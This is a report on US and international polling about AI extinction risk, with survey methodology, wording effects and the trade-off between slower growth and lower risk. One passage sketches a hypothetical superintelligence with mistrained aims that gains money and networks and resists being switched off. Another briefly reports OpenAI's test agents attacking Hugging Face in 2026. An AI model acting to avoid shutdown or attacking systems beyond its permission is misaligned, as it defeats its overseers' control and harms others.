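# Public opinion on AI extinction risk, and whether slower growth is a fair price for reducing it

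## The two questions and the tools needed to answer them

In surveys on AI extinction risk, people estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to end humanity, and say how much that worries them and what they would accept to prevent it. AI researchers answered such questions before the general public did, and by 2026 national news organisations in the United States were running their own polls. Economists and philosophers have built models of a related question, whether a society should accept slower economic growth in return for a smaller chance of extinction from AI.

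What people believe about AI extinction risk, and what they would give up to reduce it, is an empirical question. Whether slower growth is an acceptable trade-off for lower risk is a normative question that surveys alone cannot settle. The two questions are connected because a policy that slows AI involves losses, perhaps a medicine that arrives five years later or wages that rise less, and people have to weigh those losses against the danger, whether intuitively, as voters do, or with a formula, as economists do.

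Polls don't always make people weigh one goal against another. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Most also said it was highly important for the government to grow the economy. They rated each goal separately, so they could support both.

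### What could go wrong

In this report, *extinction risk* is the probability that AI causes the death of every human within a stated period. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI system to design a virus, then release it and kill everyone. *Existential risk* also covers outcomes that people survive but never recover from. For example, AI systems could come to run governments, armies and companies, and humans could lose the power to take any of them back. *Catastrophic risk* also includes very large disasters that humanity recovers from, such as a cyberattack by AI systems that cuts power to a continent for a winter and kills millions.

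The time period a risk estimate covers matters as much as its label. A 5% chance of extinction is roughly 0.05% a year if it covers a century, and about 0.5% a year if it covers the next decade.

Surveys draw these lines in different places. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a study of American attitudes, defined a "global risk" as an event that could do significant harm to at least 10% of the world's people, so a bad recession might qualify. In the same questionnaire, the worst outcome listed for advanced AI was "extremely bad", with human extinction as a possible meaning. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) labelled its worst option an "existential catastrophe". A respondent who expects people to live on under permanent machine rule could choose that option, but would have to say no to a question about extinction alone.

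Most accounts of how AI could do such damage involve either misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that a person, group or state uses AI to harm other people. For example, Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, said that someone could use AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*).

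Loss of control does not require malice. In the usual version, developers build a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything (Bostrom's term is "superintelligence"), perhaps because human-level systems help to design their successors. Its training has given it aims somewhat different from those its developers intended, but nobody notices while it is still weak. It gains access to money, computers and networks. Because it cannot achieve its aims if it is switched off, it acts to stay on, and it is better at this than people are at stopping it. Each step is uncertain, since capability may level off, testing may expose the wrong aims, or ordinary computer security may contain the system.

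### From Michie's poll to the calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered his question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

Müller and Bostrom's poll, which asked for probabilities in 2012 and 2013, is the usual starting point for expert surveys on the subject. They wrote to people who had attended any of three conferences, one on the philosophy of AI and two on human-level AI, as well as to members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied, and on average they gave an 18% probability to existential catastrophe, assuming that machines one day match humans at most jobs. This average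 may not represent the whole field, because about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults using Zhang and Dafoe's questionnaire. In the results, published in January 2019, 12% of respondents expected advanced AI to be "extremely bad" for humanity.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found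 it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the drafters hoped a short text would open up discussion.

Agreement with such a brief statement is hard to interpret, since the statement gives no probability, date, policy or economic cost. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, began a poll on the statement three days after its release and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it. Its researchers cautioned that these people might not support specific measures.

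By autumn 2026 the public had become more concerned about losing control of AI, and even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, the Los Angeles Times reported. President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. He has also called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. After meeting technology executives at the White House in September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. A September poll reported in CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

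### What "slowing down" can mean

Polls and arguments often run together slower AI development, slower economic growth and spending on safety.

Slower AI development means that companies train or release powerful systems later than they otherwise would, so that researchers and regulators have more time. Slower economic growth means that total output rises less each year. Few people in this debate want slower growth for its own sake, but it is a possible side effect of slower AI development. Spending on safety moves money and people into research, testing and security, and may not delay AI at all.

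A toy economy shows how much the prices can differ. Its output grows by 2% a year without advanced AI and by 4% with it.

- If AI arrives one year late, output is about 2% lower in every later year than it would have been.
- If the government spends 1% of output on safety, people have 1% of output less for other uses for as long as the spending lasts.
- If a policy drags growth down from 4% to 3% for good, output after twenty years is 18% lower, and the gap keeps widening.

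Someone who would accept a year's delay might well refuse permanently slower growth. Slower growth and efforts to reduce AI risk also don't reliably go together. A recession slows growth without making any AI system safer, while a pause on the largest training runs might barely affect growth for years if investors put their money elsewhere.

People's reasons for their answers also vary. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry can want slower AI without having any view on extinction.

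### Expected value

Comparing slower growth with a reduction in extinction risk requires a common measure. The standard one is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

If a country of 10 million people faces a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 10,000,000, or 100,000. A policy that cuts the chance to 0.5% saves 50,000 lives in expectation. If the policy costs each person $5,000, or $50 billion in all, it costs $1 million per expected life saved. Economists would compare that with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.

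If the same $50 billion lowered the chance only from 1% to 0.99%, it would save 1,000 lives in expectation, at $50 million each. The policy would be fifty times worse value, even though the original risk is the same. Whether a policy is worth its price therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not on the size of the risk alone, and that reduction is much harder to ask about in a poll.

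Not everyone accepts the method. In the example, either 10 million people die or nobody does, so no actual outcome will match the expected loss of 50,000 lives. Some people would give up more to avoid one total loss than to avoid many smaller losses that add up to the same amount, because a total loss leaves nobody to rebuild. Others distrust any figure that comes from multiplying an enormous loss by a probability that no one can check.

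### How to read a poll

Polls on this subject report two similar-looking percentages, the share of people who hold a view and the probability that people assign to an outcome. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH reported in October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. This figure is a share of people and does not mean that Americans put the chance of extinction at 33%.

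Poll results also depend on how respondents were recruited. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, today often from a list of home addresses, so that each address has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many recruited through online advertisements or small rewards, and the pollster weights their answers to match the population on traits such as age and education. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 study that put the same questions to three samples of each kind, almost 30,000 adults in all, and checked the results against 28 benchmarks from official sources. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, although the opt-in samples were more accurate on turnout in the 2020 election.

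Much of the error in opt-in polls seems to come from people who click "yes" whatever the question. In Pew's opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. These respondents distort estimates of rare beliefs the most. Suppose 8% of a sample says yes to everything, and 5% of the remaining, sincere respondents think AI will end humanity. The poll will show 12.6% holding that belief, but nearly two-thirds of those yes answers will come from people who say yes to everything.

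AI may now add to the problem. *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), by the pollster Gary Langer, collects estimates of the share of answers that are AI-generated, which range from 4.4% in one panel to 41% in another. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were AI-generated, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific paid for that study and built its detection tool, so it had an interest in reassuring results. Even so, the wide gap between suppliers suggests that a pollster's choice of panel matters a good deal.

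The margin of error measures only how far a poll's result might be off because the pollster reached a random sample rather than the whole population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, that is about 3 points, and doubling the sample reduces it by only about one point. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200, so small gaps between parties or age groups could often be due to chance. AAPOR also says the margin does not apply to opt-in polls.

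The margin of error also leaves out errors caused by people who refuse to answer and by badly written questions. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American election polls with the results and found that a reported margin of 3 points was in practice closer to 6. Polls on beliefs about extinction can't be checked this way because they have no equivalent of an election result.

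Wording can change answers more than any of this. Many polls ask people whether they agree with a statement, and some respondents agree with whatever they see, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Hill and Roberts tested for this in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023) by giving some respondents a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others its negation. If people had answered from belief alone, both versions would have implied the same number of believers. The numbers differed on most of the 53 questions, which they asked in the United States and China, and the overestimate sometimes reached 40 or 50 percentage points. The 59% who endorsed the 2023 statement were answering an agree/disagree question. Rethink Priorities also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, and 58% supported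 it, but that version also presented one side of the case.

A forced choice makes respondents pick one of two competing goals, so they cannot endorse both. It also reminds them of what they would give up, which can change their answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Forced choices can also distort answers, because asking people to choose between safety and growth implies that the two conflict, and under some policies they may not.

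Whoever pays for or publicises a poll may have a stake in the answer. The Center for AI Safety, which does advocacy as well as research, cited a poll in its 2023 press release in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but it gave neither the question's wording nor the pollster's name. An AI company publicising a poll on regulation would have the opposite interest. Zhang and Dafoe name their funders, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, and print the questionnaire. A stake is a reason to check the exact question and what else the pollster asked, though it does not make the result false. Rethink Priorities, to its credit, discloses that its poll included three further questions whose results it left out of the report.

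## How many people think AI could end humanity

By autumn 2026, national polls had put the share of Americans who feared extinction from AI at anywhere from a third to nearly three-quarters. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, published in October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In a poll for Politico by the London firm Public First, about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

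The table adds a spring survey by YouGov (2026), a Yahoo/YouGov poll from 2025, and an Australian survey, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). Quoted words come from the pollsters or reports of their polls.

| Poll and date | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, published September 30, 2026 | US adults | How concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
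| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Americans | How much risk of human extinction the growth of AI brings | 33% "high risk" |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15, 2026, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, online | How much risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| YouGov, March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult US citizens, opt-in panel | How concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
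| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Americans | How likely AI is to end humanity | 53% likely |
| Roy Morgan, October 2–4, 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults, by text message | Whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades" | 25% yes, 75% no |

### Concern, possibility, likelihood and degree of risk

Most of the spread in the table comes from what the pollsters asked. A woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will one day kill everyone could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, but she might choose "moderate" from Politico's options. She would not call extinction likely, so she would fall outside Yahoo's 53%. If she expects the danger in fifty years rather than twenty, she would answer no to Roy Morgan.

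Concern is the hardest of these answers to interpret as a belief that AI could end humanity. Some people answer based on how likely they think the outcome is, and others based on how bad it would be. A concerned respondent may also be thinking of people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Even two questions about concern can produce totals as far apart as Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45%, a gap of 28 points. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, a much weaker claim than YouGov's wording that it "will cause" the end of the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares are 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, so the unsure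 respondents account for roughly a third of the gap. The remaining 20 points could reflect the wording, the sampling or the nearly six months between the polls.

In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology", without naming one, would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should worry about the broad category as about AI alone. But when YouGov asked about AI a few weeks later, the total was four points higher. Chance could explain a gap that small, but the broad question clearly didn't pick up much extra worry about engineered viruses or nuclear weapons. People seem to answer such questions loosely, reacting to the threat a question names rather than adding up all the threats that a phrase covers.

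Questions about possibility are the easiest to answer yes to. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life ...* (2026) offered the answers "realistic" and "unrealistic", and a person could sincerely call a 2% chance realistic. The best-known early result came from a similar question in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults, in which 61% said that AI poses risks to humanity and 22% disagreed. As HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* noted, the poll didn't specify whether those risks meant extinction or lost jobs. Roy Morgan's question also counts any "risk", but it asks about extinction by a set date, and only a quarter of Australians said yes.

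Politico's poll of 2,064 people can produce a headline figure of 17% (almost certain), 37% (at least significant) or 63% (at least moderate), depending on where one draws the line. The 37% is close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" in the ABC poll, which is some evidence that the two polls measured a similar belief. But none of these labels has a number attached, so one person's moderate risk may be 5% and another's 40%.

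Poll results also differ widely for "likely", which ought to be the clearest of these words because most people use it for something more probable than not. Yahoo/YouGov's 53% is nearly double the 27% of registered voters who called AI extinction likely in a June 2026 poll for the magazine The Argument, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). It would be unsafe to conclude from this that belief halved in the eight months between the polls.

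### The trend since 2023

Because wording matters this much, only a repeated question can show a trend. The 61% from 2023 should not be compared with Politico's 63%, which would suggest no change, or with ABC's 33%, which would suggest a sharp fall. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run statistics, notes that comparable long-term data on public opinion about AI is rare.

YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction itself. In 2023 it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. The figure had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported from a survey of 1,110 adults. YouGov (2025) then found an increase between March and June 2025, and by April 2026 the figure was 45%, one point below the first 2023 result.

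The fall and the recovery are both too large to be explained by chance in samples of this size, but their cause is less clear. The first poll was taken amid public calls to pause large AI experiments, and attention may have faded afterwards. The surrounding questions also changed. In 2023 the extinction question was the last of three. In April 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions on AI, and respondents had already rated dangers ranging from deepfakes to harmful weapons. Rating those dangers could itself have raised concern, which may explain part of the recovery.

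Over three years, answers to one question stayed between 36% and 46%. In Politico's poll, lowering the threshold from "almost certain" to "moderate" raises the total by 46 points.

Roy Morgan has asked Australians about this twice, and the share who saw a risk of extinction within two decades rose from 20% in 2023 to 25% in October 2025. The later figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the increase is probably real, but two polls aren't enough to show whether it was steady. YouGov's American figures dipped and then partly recovered over much the same period.

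Broader unease about AI followed a different trend. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All US adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
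|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

General concern jumped in 2023 and then stayed level, including in 2024. Worry about extinction can evidently fall while unease about AI in daily life holds steady, so one is a poor measure of the other. Democrats also became more concerned and Republicans less, but these shifts almost cancel out in the national total.

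### Before and after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. The attack looks like the kind of event that could change public opinion on losing control of AI.

The cleanest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. But someone badly shaken by the attack could still expect AI to help with her email, so this question may not measure the kind of worry the attack would cause.

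The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) covers a second repeated survey, in which 1,241 members of a probability-based panel answered both in February–March and between June 16 and July 19. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so the survey could detect a shift in opinion. It mostly provides a baseline, showing that views of AI's impact were stable going into the summer, because the second wave ended the day before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Neither wave included a question on extinction.

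The evidence that opinion has really changed comes mainly from YouGov. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but has barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their shift alone would raise the national figure by about five points. A second YouGov article from the same month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, also suggests that concern is growing, as does the Associated Press-NORC finding that people had become more concerned about losing control of AI.

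Still, much of the increase among liberals may have come before the incidents. A comparison that starts in 2023 doesn't show when the increase happened, and Pew's June survey, conducted before the attack, found that general concern among liberal Democrats had already risen from 45% in 2023 to 63%.

The September polls also followed a burst of warnings from inside the industry. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) notes that Public First polled people just as current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were telling the press that AI could kill everyone. Many people were probably receptive to these warnings. Although Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and only 26% called it marketing. Answers given in that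 fortnight would reflect both the warnings and the hacking incident, and perhaps a short-lived peak in attention.

The incidents may have strengthened fears of extinction, especially on the left, but the repeated questions show no broad turn against AI after July.

### Party, age and sex

In 2023 the right was, if anything, more worried than the left. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's voters saw risks to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. Most polls from 2026 show the reverse. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. Almost all of that gap came from the "significant" option, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. In both groups, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain.

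The size of the gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. When YouGov asked in April about the end of the human race, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a difference that could be due to chance. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. When YouGov's September poll for The Economist asked about the risks of AI in general, 53% of Democrats called them very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

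Some polls don't fit this pattern. Fox News surveyed 1,004 registered voters in late February and early March 2026 for *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, and 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was 58% among Republicans and 63% among very conservative voters. Fox drew its sample from a voter file and reached most people by telephone, whereas YouGov uses an online panel, and "take control" may bring to mind a different fear from extinction. CBS News, whose poll YouGov conducted only days before the one for The Economist, reported that views of AI did not closely follow age or party. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. A partisan divide seems to be forming, but it is recent and much clearer for AI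 in general than for extinction.

It is unclear why a partisan gap is forming. Trump has played down the danger while treating AI as an economic priority, and some of his supporters may have followed him. That would fit the 14-point drop in general concern about AI that Pew found among conservative Republicans since 2023. It wouldn't explain why concern among liberal Democrats rose by 18 points, unless they were reacting against him.

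Men and women differ less in their fears of extinction than in their other attitudes to AI. In YouGov's April survey, 48% of women and 40% of men expected AI to have negative effects on society, but 46% of women and 45% of men feared it could end the human race. In Australia, 69% of women and 61% of men said that AI creates more problems than it solves, but 24% of women and 26% of men saw a risk of extinction.

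Findings on age are inconsistent. In YouGov's April survey, concern about extinction ranged from 43% among people under 45 to 48% among those aged 45 to 64. Roy Morgan's much larger sample shows a clearer pattern, from a high of 32% among Australians aged 25 to 34 to a low of 21% among those over 65. Younger people were also more pessimistic in Annenberg's survey, where 47% of respondents aged 18 to 29 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States, compared with 30% of those over 65.

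The intensity of worry varies with income and ethnicity. In YouGov's April survey, 22% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 15% of those above $100,000. The figure was 27% among Hispanic respondents, 25% among Black respondents and 14% among white respondents. When the "somewhat concerned" are included, the three groups are within four points of each other. The Hispanic and Black subgroups had only about 150 people each, but Fox also found above-average concern among Hispanic voters and poorer households.

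Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably make people less afraid of it. At the end of 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Respondents rated their own knowledge, though, and worry may lead people to read more about AI. In Clearer Thinking's analysis, demographic factors together explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were about AI.

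### Other countries

Politico's poll is the best international comparison because Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries the same question on the same three days. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the results, covers the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Spain. In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. The American total of about 63% is near the top of this narrow range.

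Americans stand out more in the share who thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. In the United States 17% thought so, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five. The poll has only one reading for Germany, France and Spain, so it can't show whether fear is growing there.

In Britain, an April survey by King's College London (2026) found that 41% of 2,000 people aged 16 and over said they were afraid of AI, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after a week of public warnings. Neither result is about extinction in particular, and people can also fear AI because of their jobs or privacy.

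The Australian figure of 25% is lower than these, but the difference could be due to Roy Morgan's question, which set a deadline and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The figure therefore doesn't show that Australians are less worried than Canadians.

Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that the polling firm Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults in Russia online on November 3–6, 2026, about whether fears that AI could slip out of human control were justified or exaggerated. About 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified, a total of 59%, while 31% thought them exaggerated. The nearest American equivalent is Fox's question about AI taking control of humans, but its figure of 52% is not strictly comparable, because a person can consider a fear justified without being very worried. Losing control of AI also would not necessarily lead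 to extinction.

In Russia, the share who considered the fears justified rose from 49% among adults under 30 to 68% among those over 60, whereas in Australia the oldest group was the least likely to see a risk of extinction. The two surveys asked about different dangers, so the contrast may be due as much to the questions as to the countries.

People also tend to rank some other dangers above AI. In 2023 YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. When YouGov later asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes from a list, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, depending on the country, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

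## How the form of the question changes the estimate

The numbers people give for AI extinction risk depend so heavily on the form of the question that the same group can look worried in one survey and almost unconcerned in another, even though a number should be less vague than an answer such as "likely" or "high risk".

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect comes from a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament to collect estimates of extinction risk from experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts). For comparison, the institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through the survey company Prolific. The graduates answered in percentages, and their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

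The institute surveyed the same sample again, first showing people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages, no examples | Median in odds, after the examples | Size of the drop |
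|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The institute introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time, and either could have lowered the answers. People mostly see odds used for lotteries and other unlikely events, so the format may suggest a tiny number. The examples may have acted as anchors, numbers that people start from and adjust too little. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

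To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples, researchers would need to assign people randomly to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and only one group in each pair would see the examples. The percentage group that saw them would be shown lightning as 0.0003%.

A partial test suggests that the examples caused some of the difference in estimates. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that when his team later removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that AI extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. Someone answering in percentages may use 1% in the same way, since it is the smallest whole number above zero.

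Even people experienced in public policy can give probabilities that seem at odds with how they describe a risk. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

Lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure made her estimate higher and more accurate, but that can be checked only against death statistics, which don't exist for extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

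As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. Their answers would probably move less, because forecasters are used to working with odds and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament. Still, a drop of only a thousandfold would turn an estimate of 3% into 1 in 33,000. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that AI researchers' forecasts also differed depending on whether a question fixed the year and asked for a probability or fixed the probability and asked for a year, although the two forms are logically equivalent.

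### Why the average, the middle and the commonest answer differ

A survey can produce several headline numbers even when everyone answers in the same format. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

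Ten invented answers, in percent, show this pattern: 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 87. The mean is 26%, the median is 15% (halfway between the two middle answers, 10 and 20), and the most common answer is 1%. The mean is high because a few people give very large numbers, and no one can answer below zero to balance them.

If the three people who said 1% really meant one in a million, the mean would fall only to 25.7% and the median would stay at 15%, but the most common answer would be ten thousand times smaller. The percentage format hides disagreement at the bottom of the scale, where the odds format spreads answers out.

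The median can also be unstable when opinion is split. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk asking how likely humanity was to go extinct within 50 years. Two of them had identical wording and more than 200 respondents each, but the median was 1% in one and well below a thousandth of a percent in the other. If nearly half of a sample gives tiny estimates and nearly half gives 1% or more, a few respondents can move the median from one group to the other.

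Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical respondent. The mean gives every answer equal weight, so it suits an expected-value calculation based on the public's view, but a few careless or insincere answers can inflate it. The two can also differ greatly. The graduates' median for AI extinction was 1 in 30 million, but their mean could still be above 5% if just over one in ten gave extinction a 50% chance.

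### Naming a cause or picking it from a list

A pollster can also ask what is most likely to end humanity, instead of asking for a probability. The share of people who choose AI then depends on whether it appears on a list. When the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory asked people to write down three likely causes of extinction by 2100, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*).

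Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in summer 2024 and compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named from memory, 2024 | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
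| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

The share of people who chose AI from YouGov's list was nearly twice the share who named it from memory in the other survey. This was despite YouGov's respondents seeming to have picked about two causes each, while most people in the other survey wrote down three, which should have made the list figures lower. More people also chose nuclear war from the list than named it from memory, but many of those answering from memory wrote only "war". Counting every mention of war or weapons of mass destruction brings the from-memory share to 75%.

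Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly. A little evidence supports the second explanation. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. People's median guess for the share of the population that held this view was 13%. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their own belief, but people may also overestimate how worried others are.

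The figure falls further when respondents can choose only one cause. In the same survey, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Yet 22% of the same respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years, so at least four-fifths of that group put some other danger first.

### YouGov's redesigned poll

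In early April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Critics on social media and in the press objected that the question seemed to assume AI could end humanity, and that it came right after a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from April 7 to 11, moving the question about a pause to the end and dropping one about AI overtaking human intelligence. Respondents first considered how likely humanity was to end from any cause, then rated AI alongside eight other threats. They could call extinction by AI "impossible", and the 10% who chose that answer skipped the question about concern. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46%.

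This is good evidence that the first result didn't depend on the earlier questions or the missing "impossible" option. But the new poll changed several things at once, so some effects may have cancelled out. The option to say "impossible" could have lowered concern while the list of threats raised it.

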